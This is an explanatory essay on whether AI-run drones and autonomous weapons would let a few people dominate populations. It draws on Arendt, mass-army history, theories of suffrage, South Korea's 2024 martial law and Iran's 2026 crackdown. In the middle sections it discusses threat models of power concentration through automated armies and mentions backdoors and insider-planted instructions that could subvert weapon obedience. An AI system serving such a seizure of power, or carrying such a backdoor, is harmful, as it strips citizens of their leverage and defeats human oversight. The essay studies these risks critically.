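# Who holds armed force when weapons are run by AI

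## The question, the terms and the two arguments

Governments have always needed people to fight for them. A ruler with a million soldiers needs a million people to obey, and any of them can desert, shoot to miss or switch sides. Artificial intelligence (AI) and cheap drones put that need in doubt. Armies now buy small uncrewed aircraft in very large numbers, and engineers are automating more of their flying, searching and attacking. The question is whom a ruler with a million drones still needs. Some writers argue that he needs almost nobody, so whoever commands the machines can dominate everyone else. Others point to the people who make the parts, maintain the machines and answer for them in court, and conclude that control of armed force will stay spread among many people.

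In November 2025 the US Army Secretary, Dan Driscoll, confirmed a plan to buy a million drones over two to three years, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Army Secretary Signals Demand for UAS and C-UAS Tech*. Many small attack drones fly once and explode, so one pilot can use many of them in turn. Software reduces the number of pilots further. DroneXL (2026) reports that China's army has demonstrated a single operator controlling 200 drones. At that ratio 5,000 people, roughly a large brigade, could keep a million drones in the air at once. The real number would be higher, because an operator may not manage 200 drones in battle and the 5,000 exclude everyone who charges batteries, loads explosives and builds replacements, but it is still much easier to find 5,000 loyal people than a million.

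### Force and degrees of autonomy

A person or group holds force if they can have violence used or stopped by their own decision. A general holds force if his battalion will fire on his order. Because stopping violence counts too, a battalion that can refuse the order also holds force in part, as does a supplier who can ground the aircraft.

Weapons differ in how much a person controls them. A remotely piloted drone is an uncrewed aircraft that someone steers over a radio or cable link, and most armed drones still work this way. In the second year of Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine, the radio programme Reveal reported that soldiers on the ground controlled most of the drones there, though many drones took some actions on their own. Christian Brose, an executive at the arms maker Anduril, told the columnist Ross Douthat that soldiers carry small one-way attack drones by hand, use their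 sensors to look for people or equipment, and fly them with their explosive charges straight into the target. Some models can also fly themselves.

Terminal guidance goes a step further by having software steer a drone through the last part of its flight to a target a person has chosen. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* (March 2026) gives the example of the Bumblebee, a drone that companies under former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt supply to Ukraine. After a human selects the target, the drone can do the rest, including the strike.

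An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that warships carry against incoming missiles, can already do this, and Common Dreams (2015) notes that Human Rights Watch calls it a prototype of the fully autonomous weapon. States dispute the exact definition, and the Pentagon has its own. Autonomous weapons have been at sea for decades under the definition above. A stricter definition, which Transformer takes from the *New York Times*, requires a weapon to have endurance and flexibility and to identify, rank and pursue several kinds of target by itself, and no such weapon had yet appeared. The stricter definition is the one that matters for political control, because a gun that shoots down missiles cannot disperse a crowd. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, made a similar distinction in a CBS interview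 transcribed by The Singju Post. He distinguished the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine from weapons that fire with no human involvement, and said today's AI was nowhere near reliable enough for the latter.

"Human in the loop" means that a person must approve each attack by a weapon before it happens. Robohub's *Losing Humanity* (2012) reported that a human operator still authorised every strike by a military robot. Even with this approval, *There are no heroes in commercial AI* by Marcus points out, people who must approve many targets quickly and trust the machine too much will make serious errors. Someone who approves everything could in principle refuse an order but may never do so.

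### The dominance argument

The case that AI weapons favour whoever commands them has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To hold force over a population, a ruler needs many other people to cooperate.
2. Because those people can withhold their cooperation, soldiers, and the citizens from whom rulers recruit them, have leverage over the ruler.
3. AI-run weapons can replace that cooperation.
4. So leverage passes from soldiers and citizens to whoever commands the weapons.

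Noah Smith uses the history of mass armies to defend the first two premises in his essays on drones, but the argument is older than armed drones. The political theorist Hannah Arendt reached it in *On Violence* (1969) by distinguishing power from violence, which most writers on politics treat as near synonyms. She defines power as the ability of people to act together. It belongs to a group and disappears when the group breaks up. Violence relies on implements and, up to a point, doesn't require large numbers of people.

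Governments use both power and violence, and Arendt held that their violence depends on their power. A state always outguns its own citizens, but the advantage lasts only as long as soldiers and police are prepared to use their weapons. Once they refuse, the weapons change hands, as happened in the Hungarian revolution, sometimes within a few hours. Even a tyrant needs helpers, though perhaps not many, and a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers. Slaves outnumbered their owners, who relied on solidarity with one another. During the French unrest of 1968, de Gaulle travelled to Germany to see his generals and made concessions to win their support. Arendt remarks that he would never have had to leave Paris if commands had been enough.

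She then makes an exception for robot soldiers, which would remove the human factor completely and might allow "one man with a push button" to destroy anyone he pleased. She thought only that development could change the priority of power over violence. The passage had already appeared in her magazine essay *Reflections on Violence* (1969), where she also observed that one machine-gunner can hold hundreds of well-organised people at bay. The two remarks are consistent because, although weapons had long allowed a few people to overpower many, the machine-gunner still had to agree to fire.

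Arendt took her robots from a forecast by the engineer M. W. Thring, who expected them to make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years". More than half a century later, that has not happened, which is a reason to distrust dates in newer versions of the argument. Arendt's claim about what such machines would do does not depend on his timetable. But the claim is limited, because she also held that violence can destroy power and can never create it. Being able to kill would therefore not by itself enable the man with the button to govern. The four steps do not settle whether he could get anyone to run the railways.

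Later writers kept the exception but mostly dropped her vocabulary. Human Rights Watch (2012), calling for a ban, warned that autocrats could use fully autonomous weapons against their own people. International Business Times reported that the group also warned such rulers could subjugate a population without fearing revolt. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) write that a dictator now relies on a coalition to administer the state and put down uprisings, and that its members can abandon or overthrow him. They argue that an automated army and police force, built for total loyalty, would free him from relying on them.

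In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei makes the same point about autocracies, which now need humans to carry out their orders and are limited by how inhumane those humans are willing to be. He extends the point to democracies. His main fear is that one person or a handful could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. In an interview that Salon (2026) quotes, he said that constitutional protections in the military depend on humans who would, we hope, disobey an illegal order. PPC Land reports that he has used the figure of 10 million drones controlled by a small group or even one person. At 200 drones per operator, that fleet would need 50,000 people, so his scenario assumes software far more advanced than that in the Chinese demonstration. The essay is explicitly about AI much more powerful than today's.

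These writers all argue from premises, and none can point to a ruler who has replaced his soldiers. The step from replacement to leverage also assumes, not always explicitly, that the machines obey the person nominally in charge. The Hannah Arendt Center's *The Weakening of Power Through Violence* reads Arendt's exception as covering only perfectly obedient robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse list backdoors, instructions planted by insiders, and cyberattacks as ways that obedience could fail. In those cases somebody still commands the weapons, but it may be a programmer or a foreign state.

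Premise 3 can also be partly true. A ruler can escape most of people's leverage while still needing some of them. Reducing the number he needs from a million to 5,000 may be enough, because he can choose the 5,000 for loyalty, pay them well and watch them closely. This makes the dominance argument harder to refute than its push-button version, in which he needs no one, because showing that he still needs some people is not enough to refute it.

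### The dependence argument

Opponents can accept the first two premises. They need premise 2, because they claim that the people a drone army still requires have leverage of their own. Their objections concern supply, upkeep and law.

The objection from supply denies premise 3. It holds that armed force still depends on human cooperation, but from the people who make the machines rather than from soldiers. Driscoll described the American plan in a CBS News interview quoted by The Droning Company. He named sensors, brushless motors and circuit boards as parts that private firms find really hard to get, and spoke of catching up with the Chinese. Amodei fears drone armies, but he also calls chips and the tools for making them the greatest single bottleneck to powerful AI.

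Software can also be a supply, and whether someone can cut it off depends on where it runs. An edge device is a computer inside the weapon that can run AI without a link to a data centre. According to Transformer, drones in Ukraine often use both edge devices and data centres. A cheap Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card, judges in a split second whether something is a target, while other work is done in a data centre. The data centre's owner can cut the link at any time, but that does not stop a program already on the drone.

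The objection from upkeep is meant for a ruler whose full warehouses might let him dismiss the points above. It denies premise 3 over a longer period, because batteries fade, motors wear out, and software needs changing when the enemy changes his, so people with the right skills have to keep coming to work. It is less clear how many people are needed and where they must come from. The Washington Times (2026) reports that American soldiers can now print replacement drone parts in the field during exercises. Someone still has to make the repairs, but for those parts that person is already in the unit, and no outside contractor has a say.

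Law can block premise 3 by forbidding the replacement, that is, by requiring a human decision before an attack. According to Nonzero, a Pentagon official claimed that the department's own regulations already forbid removing human judgement entirely from the process. Law can also block the step from premise 3 to the conclusion. Under the rule of command responsibility, commanders answer for crimes by their forces if they knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them, so a person who commands machines may still have to fear a court. But a court needs police or soldiers to carry out its judgment, and if the ruler's machines outmatch them, the objection relies on the cooperation whose loss is in dispute. The objection looks strongest at an earlier stage, while the people who build, buy and deploy the weapons can still expect a prosecution to succeed.

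### Which humans remain necessary

Roger Berkowitz saw the weak point in the dependence argument early. In the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), he grants that people must build, program and maintain drones and that no tyrant is fully autonomous. But he argues that these jobs differ from arresting and killing dissenters, and that programmers and electricians find their work far easier to justify. He gives no evidence for this, and it may well vary from trade to trade. Still, his argument shows that a list of indispensable workers leaves out how easily they can justify their work.

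Suppose a country can't keep its drones flying without motors from a factory abroad. Its ruler is then not all-powerful, as the objection from supply claims, but his citizens have gained very little. The factory's owners, or the government above them, will withhold motors for their own reasons, and they may be content to keep selling while he fires on a crowd. A conscript ordered to fire on the same crowd may refuse because he has a cousin in it, and his refusal stops the shot. If the factory refuses to sell, the ruler only loses next month's deliveries. A foreign parts maker's leverage over the ruler is therefore no substitute for his citizens' leverage, even when it is larger.

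Leverage can also move without reaching the public. Driscoll wants to make the scarce components on Army bases, which would loosen Chinese suppliers' hold on American drones. Most of the leverage those suppliers lost would go to the Army, and perhaps some to the workers on the production lines.

Who holds force in a given case depends on who can give the order, who can refuse it, who can cut off supply or upkeep, and who is legally responsible. With the Bumblebee, a commander can order a strike and the operator can refuse to pick the target, though once he has picked it, the drone may need nothing more from him. Schmidt's companies can stop deliveries. The commander and the operator are both legally responsible for the choice of target, because people made it. If software chose the target, the companies could still stop deliveries, but no operator could refuse, and lawyers would have to argue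 over who was responsible for the strike.

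## Mass armies and political rights

According to the dominance argument, citizens lose leverage when machines replace soldiers. This assumes that they once gained something from that leverage. Writers who defend the assumption usually argue from history that rulers came to need very large numbers of ordinary men and gave them political rights in return, so a ruler who no longer needs the men may withdraw those rights. If people won the vote for some other reason, drones may threaten it less, or in a different way.

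### Smith's gun and drone

The economics writer Noah Smith argued in March 2014 that guns gave ordinary people power, in a piece published on his blog as *The Robot Lords and the end of People Power* and on the news site Quartz as *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*. In his account, the battlefield of 1400 was dominated by the horse archer, a nobleman who had trained for war all his life. Then a farmer with a gun and two weeks' practice shot him off his horse. Because guns were cheap and easy to learn, winning a war came to depend on motivating huge numbers of people rather than on the loyalty of a few experts. Smith calls the centuries since then the age of People Power. He acknowledges that it didn't always bring freedom, citing the Soviet Union and Mao's China, but he thinks that even Stalin and Mao had to win popular support.

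Smith fears that autonomous drones would end People Power if they cost less than infantry at any scale, because the few could then do what they liked to the many, whatever the many thought. Rich countries have long had bombers and tanks that can destroy infantry, but these are so expensive that guerrillas with AK-47 rifles can still wear those countries down, and he points to Afghanistan and Iraq as examples. He compares a country with such cheap drones to Saudi Arabia, whose government is funded by oil rather than by its people's work, and asks what happens there as repression gets cheaper.

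Smith was tentative about the history. He allowed that the gun might have freed the peasants, but so might the printing press, capitalism or the sailing ship. In November 2025 he returned to the subject on his blog Noahpinion. *The future of war is the future of society* gives a reason to expect the prices to keep diverging. As economies grow, earnings rise and societies put a higher value on each life, and both make soldiers more expensive. The post doesn't mention the Robot Lords of 2014. Smith now expects wars that need more capital, more knowledge and fewer people, and he worries that democracies will adapt too slowly. He also mentions, awkwardly for his older account, that firearms were common by the 1400s but armies of hundreds of thousands appeared only in the 1600s. Those armies required states that could tax and borrow enough to pay for them.

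Voting rights took much longer still to arrive. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives a similar account of gunpowder and the knight. One reader replied that longbows, pikes and guns had convincingly beaten mounted cavalry by about 1500, and asked, "so then where was the democracy?"

### The military participation ratio

A better version of the claim is based on how many people take part in the military, rather than on the gun. In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), the sociologist Stanislav Andreski defined the military participation ratio as the share of a population that serves in or directly supports its armed forces. He argued that the gap between the top and the bottom of a society tends to narrow when this ratio rises, because rulers have to offer something to people whose help they need, and can widen again when it falls.

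In 1918 the British Army had about 3.8 million men in a country of about 45 million, which is 8.4% of the population, or one person in twelve. Today the army, navy and air force together have roughly 140,000 regulars in a country of about 69 million, which is 0.2%, or one person in 500. The share has fallen about fortyfold, and the true fall is larger, because the 1918 figure leaves out sailors, airmen and everyone in the munitions factories. Britain would now need 5.8 million soldiers to match the 1918 share.

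The ratio doesn't show who the soldiers are, though, which matters a good deal for leverage. In a 2023 essay for Project Syndicate, the historian Harold James notes that Vladimir Putin has relied on mercenaries, prisoners and people from outlying regions to fight in Ukraine because he considers the residents of Moscow and St Petersburg unsuited to it. A ruler who recruits this way can field a large army and still owe little to the people best placed to challenge him.

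### What made armies large

If numbers gave ordinary people leverage, it matters when and why armies grew. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) measures the armies of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000, both in total and as a share of population. In war years, the share averaged 1.8% in the seventeenth century, 1.6% in the eighteenth and 1.7% in the nineteenth. It doubled to 3.4% in the twentieth, with a peak of 16.1%. The highest value in the data is Sweden's 19% in 1632, but that army included large numbers of hired foreigners, who had no obvious claim to a say in Swedish politics.

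They then tested whether armies changed size after any of three dates. In 1789 the French Revolution began, which many scholars credit with inventing the "nation in arms". In 1859 France became the first country to make major use of railways in a war. By about 1970 cruise missiles had become practical. The test covers 443 cases of a great power at war in a given year, and compares each country with itself over time so that permanently large countries don't distort the result.

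Army size showed no detectable change after 1789, with an estimated fall of 24,000 men and a standard error of 138,000. After 1859, armies were on average 2 million men larger, and the share of the population serving was 2.1 percentage points higher. That increase alone exceeds the average share serving in the eighteenth century. After 1970, the share fell by about as much. Most of the rise comes from the two world wars, so the specific date of 1859 shouldn't be treated as too important.

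Onorato and colleagues explain the rise of mass armies mostly in terms of food. Before railways, an army ate what it could find on the land it crossed, and Napoleon's armies moved fast partly because they would have starved if they had stayed put. An army of millions could not have lived this way even on the move, but trains could feed it and the telegraph could carry its orders. In a second test, they added each country's length of railway track and whether it had cruise missiles. Mobilisation was higher in countries with more track and lower in those with missiles, and the time period no longer predicted it once these were included. Governments that expected a war might have built more railways, but other research suggests that they tended to take control of existing lines instead. No similar evidence rules out this kind of problem for missiles, and great powers have fought few wars since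 1970, so the explanation for the decline of mass armies has weaker support than the explanation for their rise.

This is a serious problem for Smith's account, because guns dominated European battlefields for centuries before the share of people under arms rose. It fits Andreski's account better. Universal conscription, in which a rich man can't buy a substitute, mostly came after the railways: in Austria-Hungary in 1868, Russia in 1874, France in 1905, Britain in 1916 and the United States in 1917. European governments widened the vote over much the same decades. The timing matches only loosely, since Russia had no elected national parliament until about thirty years after 1874, and most white American men could vote long before the 1917 draft.

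Responding to Smith, the economic historian Brad DeLong (2026) argues in *All Non-Drone Militaries Are Obsolete* that the decline of massed infantry began much earlier, at the battle of Bussaco in 1810, and that cheap rifles and then machine guns made it worse. If he is right, infantry was becoming less effective while ordinary men were gaining the vote, so any bargaining power they had must have come from the army's need for recruits, not from the superiority of a man with a rifle. Machine guns killed infantry very efficiently, and governments responded by drafting more men. A drone that kills infantry well weakens citizens politically only if it also lets a government manage with fewer soldiers.

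### War, revolution and the vote

A government that drafts millions of men may have to give them something in return. James writes that both world wars led to an extension of the vote because soldiers and their families needed a reward for their sacrifices. He adds that power is moving away from the people again now that technology does more of the fighting.

The reward could take other forms. Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni argue that the switch from mercenaries to conscripts led elites to provide public goods, take less for themselves and build a common national identity, according to the abstract of their working paper, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017). State schools benefit conscripts' families, but they can also teach conscripts to see the war as their own. The more this works, the less the government needs to concede.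 Onorato and colleagues make the related point that large armies have often gone with equal rights, though these can be meagre. The peasants who fought for the Chinese Communists in the 1940s did so after land reform had stripped landlords of their privileges, but they never got competitive elections.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue instead that the threat of revolution led elites to extend the vote. When a revolt looks likely, the elite could promise the poor money, but everyone knows that the elite may stop paying once the danger has passed. Giving the poor the vote is more credible because it hands over power that the elite can't easily take back. In this account, ordinary people's leverage comes from their ability to rebel, whether or not anyone wants them as soldiers.

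Nobody can observe the threat of a revolution directly, so Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, used revolutions in other countries as a proxy, on the theory that these alarm rulers and encourage rebels in neighbouring countries. In March 1848, for example, the Danish king watched revolution spread across Central Europe and made concessions to the crowd outside his palace. They recorded 42 revolutionary events in Europe between 1820 and 1938 and used the 16 largest in their main tests. They tracked the share of adults who could vote in twelve western European countries, leaving aside women's suffrage, and the dates of reforms in a wider group of 21.

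After controlling for income, schooling, urbanisation and war, Aidt and Jensen found that each additional revolution abroad was associated with a rise of about two percentage points in the share of men who could vote and a 75% increase in the odds of a reform. Countries that were ready to democratise anyway might also have been the most exposed to foreign revolutions, but Aidt and Jensen calculate that such unmeasured differences would have to matter at least 2.5 times as much as the measured ones to account for the whole result.

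Aidt and Jensen also report some evidence that war triggered reform, so their findings do not rule out the soldiers' account. Their measure of war records only whether a country was fighting in a given year, which makes it a poor test of Andreski's argument about how many people took part. The effects of the First World War are especially hard to separate from those of the Russian Revolution, which happened during it. The Netherlands, Sweden and Norway had not fought, yet all three widened the vote after the upheavals in Russia and Hungary, which fits the revolutionary account better. The Dutch did, however, keep a large conscript army at the border. Aidt and Jensen trace the process behind Britain's 1918 reform to a bill of 1912, four years before conscription, although the reform looks like a reward for service in the trenches.

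It would be a mistake to find this reassuring about drones. In Aidt and Jensen's version of the theory, an elite that expects a revolt prefers giving people the vote to repressing them when

$$\sigma > \frac{y_A - y_D}{1-\beta}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the cost of repression, $y_A$ and $y_D$ are the elite's yearly income under autocracy and under democracy, and $\beta$ is how much it values next year's income compared with this year's. The right-hand side is the elite's total expected loss from democracy, now and later. Suppose, for illustration, that the elite gets 10 a year under autocracy and 8 under democracy, and that $\beta$ is 0.9. Its loss from democracy is then 2 ÷ 0.1, or 20. If repression costs 30, the elite extends the vote. If machines cut that cost to 10, the elite uses them to repress instead.

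So drones could weaken ordinary people even if soldiers never won anyone the vote. The two accounts overlap, because the chance that soldiers will refuse to carry out repression is part of what deters it. But the inequality describes an elite that already controls the state and hasn't yet shared power. In an established democracy, someone would first have to seize the drones or win command of them.

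### Rights after conscription

Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973. Neither government has since taken the vote away from the people it no longer drafts, which counts against the view that governments grant the vote in return for military service. The clearest example is the American voting age, which the United States lowered from 21 to 18 in 1971, during the Vietnam draft. Campaigners argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote. The draft ended two years later, but eighteen-year-olds can still vote.

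Mussolini's Italy and the Soviet Union both had universal conscription but no free elections, which also counts against the claim linking mass armies to political rights. Germany fits the claim better until 1935. All adult Germans gained the vote just after a mass army came home in 1918. The Treaty of Versailles then cut the army to 100,000 men, and by 1933 democracy was gone. Hitler reintroduced conscription in 1935, but democracy did not return with it.

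Defenders of the claim can reply that institutions outlast what caused them. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory gives this reply some support, because in it the vote is worth having only if it lasts after the danger to the elite has passed. Once everybody votes, a party that proposes to disenfranchise people has to face them at the next election. But democracy has sometimes gone backwards, and Aidt and Jensen list France under its Second Empire, and Italy, Austria, Spain, Portugal and Germany between the world wars, as examples. The reply is also very hard to refute, since defenders can always say that the decay has yet to arrive. Sixty-six years in Britain suggests that if participation matters by itself, it acts slowly.

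Another possibility is that governments still need their citizens as taxpayers. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* mentions the familiar explanation that democracies succeed because people will pay higher taxes to a state they regard as their own. Britain and the United States stopped drafting people but went on taxing their work. An automated army wouldn't change that, though an automated economy might, which is why Smith's comparison with Saudi Arabia is about income as much as weapons.

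Commenters on the post disagreed about this. One held that a government can't draw much power from a modern economy whose people reject it. Another answered that a ruler with robots needs only the mines and resources to build more robots. The first replied that no number of robots could secure a mine against a truly hostile population unless the ruler was willing to kill or displace everyone nearby. Smith concedes that drones in Ukraine can't yet hold territory without people. Another commenter said the disagreement depends on whether the ruler would be willing to kill or displace people on that scale, which is probably right. A government has less use for legitimacy if it would consider mass killing, which a legitimate government doesn't need to do.

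The decades since 1960 are good evidence against the idea that rights depend on large armies, but very little evidence about armies with hardly any people in them. Recruits have bargaining power when a government needs a great many of them, and Britain's recruits lost most of theirs as the ratio fell fortyfold. A soldier's ability to refuse an order doesn't depend on the ratio. Britain's 140,000 regulars could still decline to fire on a crowd, and in South Korea in December 2024 it mattered that soldiers held back. AI weapons would remove that ability to refuse, which the end of conscription never did.

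### Drone operators as a new class

Drones also need people, at least for now. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* suggests that a state's ability to make weapons may stop depending on its popularity. A commenter objected that the post had its history backwards, arguing that liberty came when the most effective soldiers were a well-trained middle class, large enough that rulers needed a vote to find out how to please it and educated enough to organise. In the commenter's account, masses of interchangeable peasants never produced liberty. One example was Athens, where the heavy infantry made up the voting public. Another reader added the skilled rowers of Athenian warships, who were mostly middle or lower class. Where the chariot was the decisive weapon, a small elite could hold power because nobody else could build chariots.

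The commenter then described two futures. In one, the decisive fighter is a young middle-class engineer with a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft whose pilot sees through its camera. Countries would have to inspire such people and would give them plenty of initiative. In the other, the decisive fighter is an executive who controls an AI model worth billions. Power would then lie with ten to a thousand technology magnates and a few thousand to tens of thousands of exceptional engineers, while everyone else would face surveillance and manipulation.

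One problem with the first future is that drone crews are a small share of the population. Smith's May 2026 post, *All non-drone militaries are obsolete*, puts Ukraine's use of FPV drones at around 60,000 a day. That looks like an upper limit, because a manufacturer he interviewed said the country built 4 million in all of last year. If each flight takes a pilot 30 minutes and a pilot flies for five hours a day, 60,000 flights need 6,000 pilots. Allowing five people per pilot, to cover rest days and the rest of the crew, brings the total to 30,000, or roughly one Ukrainian in a thousand. By comparison, citizens made up 10 to 20% of the residents of Athens, according to the LessWrong post. A group as small as Ukraine's drone crews can have a lot of leverage, but it would probably bargain for itself. Medieval knights were also few, skilled and hard to replace, and they used their position to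 get privileges for themselves.

Even this leverage may not last. The manufacturer is Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company, The Fourth Law, makes software that lets drones fly themselves. He told Smith that a pilot needs a couple of months' training, but a soldier can now mark the enemy's position on a smartphone and leave the drone to find the target, bomb it and come home. He sells this technology, so he may be exaggerating. But if he is even roughly right, armies will soon have plenty of people who can operate drones, and operators will have little bargaining power.

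The drone seems similar to Smith's gun, since it costs about $500 and a beginner can use it. But a ruler who wanted a thousand guns firing needed a thousand farmers, whereas one person may be able to launch a thousand drones. Ease of use therefore gives ordinary people power only if they can also get a number of drones comparable to the government's.

The engineers in the second future would be about as numerous as the drone crews in the estimate above, and they could also refuse to work. But an army has to keep recruiting new pilots from among the young and sends them home afterwards, so pilots' grievances are likely to resemble other people's. The engineers would work for a few employers who can pay them enormous salaries, and they would rarely see the people their software was aimed at. Berkowitz's point that programmers find their work easier to justify than soldiers do is therefore more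 worrying when applied to these engineers than to the people who repair the drones.

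## South Korea, December 2024: soldiers who held back

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Lawmakers got in anyway and voted to lift martial law. Because Yoon already held office, political scientists call this an attempted self-coup, in which an elected leader uses armed force to take powers that belong to parliament and the courts. He legally commanded a large modern army and had about two and a half hours to use it before the vote, but no soldier fired a shot.

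### The night of 3 December

Yoon announced martial law on television shortly before 10.30 p.m. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), he accused opposition lawmakers of collaborating with North Korean communists and suspended political activity and press freedom. South Korea's constitution lets the National Assembly end martial law by a majority of its 300 members. To prevent that, Yoon had to keep the number of lawmakers in the chamber below 151.

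The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, and its ruling, translated in Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025), set out his orders. He told the defence minister to send troops to the Assembly, and he called the national police chief six times. The police had closed the gates soon after the broadcast, then let lawmakers through again for about half an hour. When they learned of a martial law decree banning the Assembly's activities, they shut the compound completely. Some lawmakers climbed over the walls, and others never got in.

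The first helicopters landed shortly before midnight with soldiers of the 707th Special Mission Group, the army's counter-terrorism unit. Other troops went to the National Election Commission, where they took the duty staff's phones and recorded the computer systems. The defence minister also told the head of the Defense Counterintelligence Command to locate 14 people, including the Speaker of the Assembly and party leaders, in case the army needed to arrest them.

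Around 12.30 a.m. soldiers broke windows and climbed into the main building, where parliamentary staff had blocked the way with furniture and now sprayed them with fire extinguishers. The court found that Yoon knew the Assembly did not yet have enough members for a vote when he ordered the Army Special Warfare Command and others to "break down the doors and drag out the people inside". Prosecutors also accuse him of telling another general to get in even if it meant shooting, which he denies.

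The soldiers never reached the chamber. At 1.01 a.m. all 190 lawmakers present, 18 of them from Yoon's own party, voted to end martial law. The troops withdrew soon after, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026), but Yoon resisted until about 4.30, when his Cabinet lifted the decree. He may have wanted to try again. In *On the day martial law was declared*, Kang and Kim (2026) published a transcript of helicopter radio traffic in which a crew member talks of going to the Assembly "one more time". They read this as a sign that the army was preparing to fly in more troops.

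### How much the soldiers contributed

According to the Constitutional Court, the Assembly could vote so quickly only because of "public resistance and the passive execution of duties by the military and police". Hardly anyone refused an order outright. Most soldiers and police went where their commanders sent them and then did as little as they could.

Two colonels from the Capital Defense Command later testified about how they held back. Kim Moon-sang, who helped control the airspace over Seoul, delayed the special forces' helicopters by about 40 minutes, holding them up three times because nobody would tell him what the flight was for. Cho Sung-hyun, who commanded the 1st Security Group, said his general had ordered him to drag lawmakers out. He told the troops following him not to cross the bridge to the island where the Assembly stands.

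The vote passed with 39 votes to spare, so it would have failed if 40 fewer lawmakers had got in. That many could have got in because the gates were open for half an hour, or because there were no helicopters for 40 minutes. Nobody can now say which delay decided the vote, or whether any single one did.

The lawmakers had to come at night, at some risk, and get past what the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea’s Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) calls a blockade of heavily armed soldiers and police. Thousands of citizens gathered at the gates, stood in front of army vehicles and helped lawmakers over the walls. The crowd was part of the reason the soldiers were reluctant, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two mattered more. Dragging a politician out of a building is much harder in front of thousands of people with phone cameras. Leaders of Yoon's own party also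 repudiated the deployment, so every officer watching the news could see that the president was nearly alone.

Yoon also planned badly. He announced martial law before his troops were in place, and told most of his Cabinet only minutes before the announcement. The district court that sentenced him to life imprisonment in February 2026 counted in his favour that he had not planned carefully and had tried to limit the use of physical force. The Constitutional Court rejected Yoon's claim that he only meant to warn the opposition, because the law does not recognise martial law as a warning and a warning does not require anyone to drag lawmakers out of their chamber.

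Still, the district court's point limits what the events in Seoul can show about soldiers. Even by the prosecutors' account, Yoon wanted shots fired to get through doors and didn't order an attack on the crowd. The soldiers who held back declined to manhandle politicians, which doesn't show whether they would also have declined to shoot people.

### Judging the people who half obeyed

By December 2026 prosecutors had indicted 75 people over martial law, 56 of them on insurrection charges, according to Hwang (2026) in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Two years after martial law, 75 have been indicted*. Yoon is appealing against his life sentence. Hwang also reports that the special prosecutors want the death penalty and that the appeals court will rule on 26 January 2027. A separate seven-year sentence, for offences that include using presidential guards to block his arrest, is already final.

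Judges have given commanders long prison sentences. In September 2026 a Seoul court sentenced five of them to between nine and 18 years. Yeo In-hyung of the Defense Counterintelligence Command, who had tried to have politicians arrested, got the longest term. The former head of the 707th got 12 years in August, as Financial News' *Kim Hyun-tae, former 707th Special Mission Group commander, sentenced to 12 years* (2026) reports. The national police chief also got 12 years, and the head of the Seoul police got ten.

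Courts have often acquitted people further down the ranks. Fifteen of the 56 defendants won acquittals in their first trials. In November 2026 the Supreme Court also narrowed the definition of insurrection in the former prime minister's case. A defendant must have been at least willing to accept the overthrow of the constitutional order, and knowing that it might happen is not enough to convict.

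This is probably fair to a sergeant who followed his captain through a window. But it also means that a sergeant has less to fear from a court if he obeys an unlawful order, and that fear is one of the things that might make him hesitate. His legal duty to refuse such an order has not changed.

Oddly, prosecutors have also brought insurrection charges against Cho, the colonel who stopped his troops at the bridge, and Hong Jang-won, then the deputy head of the intelligence service. The Constitutional Court found that Yoon had telephoned Hong to demand help for the counterintelligence commander, who then asked Hong to find the 14 people. Hong testified that he had refused. Both trials are at an early stage, and either man may be acquitted. But if the courts convict them, officers will learn that going slow offers no protection, because they can be punished for setting out even if they stop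 halfway to parliament. Next time some may refuse at the start, but others may decide that once they have set out, they are safer if the coup succeeds.

### Iran, January 2026

Other governments have found people willing to shoot protesters. Protests over Iran's collapsing currency began in Tehran at the end of December 2025 and spread across the country. On 8 January 2026 the government cut off the internet, and that night and the next its forces fired on crowds in many cities. The Revolutionary Guards, a military force separate from the regular army, and their volunteer militia, the Basij, did much of the killing.

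Estimates of the dead differ by a factor of almost twelve. Iran's government gave 3,117, including members of its own forces. The Human Rights Activists News Agency, a monitoring group based in the United States, had confirmed about 7,000 deaths by February. Two senior officials at Iran's health ministry told *Time* magazine that as many as 30,000 people might have died on 8 and 9 January alone, and the opposition broadcaster Iran International put the total at more than 36,500. Outsiders can't check the sources behind the two highest figures, and the lowest comes from the government whose forces did the shooting. The monitoring group's count is the most useful as a minimum, because the group tries to verify each death. Even the government's own number shows that a modern state can still find humans to kill its citizens by the thousand, without needing robots.

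### When armies defect

Eva Bellin's *Reconsidering the Robustness of Authoritarianism in the Middle East* (2012) compares the Arab revolts of 2011 to explain why some armies shoot at protesters and others don't. Bellin found that much depended on how a regime had built its army. In Tunisia the army had its own rules and career paths, and its officers could expect to keep their jobs under another government, so they let the president fall. In Syria the ruling family had filled the senior ranks with relatives and members of its own religious minority. Those officers expected to lose everything if the regime fell, so they fired on protesters. Bellin also gives weight to the size and character of the protests, since shooting a huge, peaceful and socially mixed crowd does more damage to an army's discipline and reputation.

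A South Korean president serves a single five-year term, so a colonel who obeys him will spend most of his career under other presidents. Officers of Iran's Revolutionary Guards have no such prospect. Their force exists to protect the Islamic Republic and owns a large business empire, and many of them could expect prison or worse if the regime fell.

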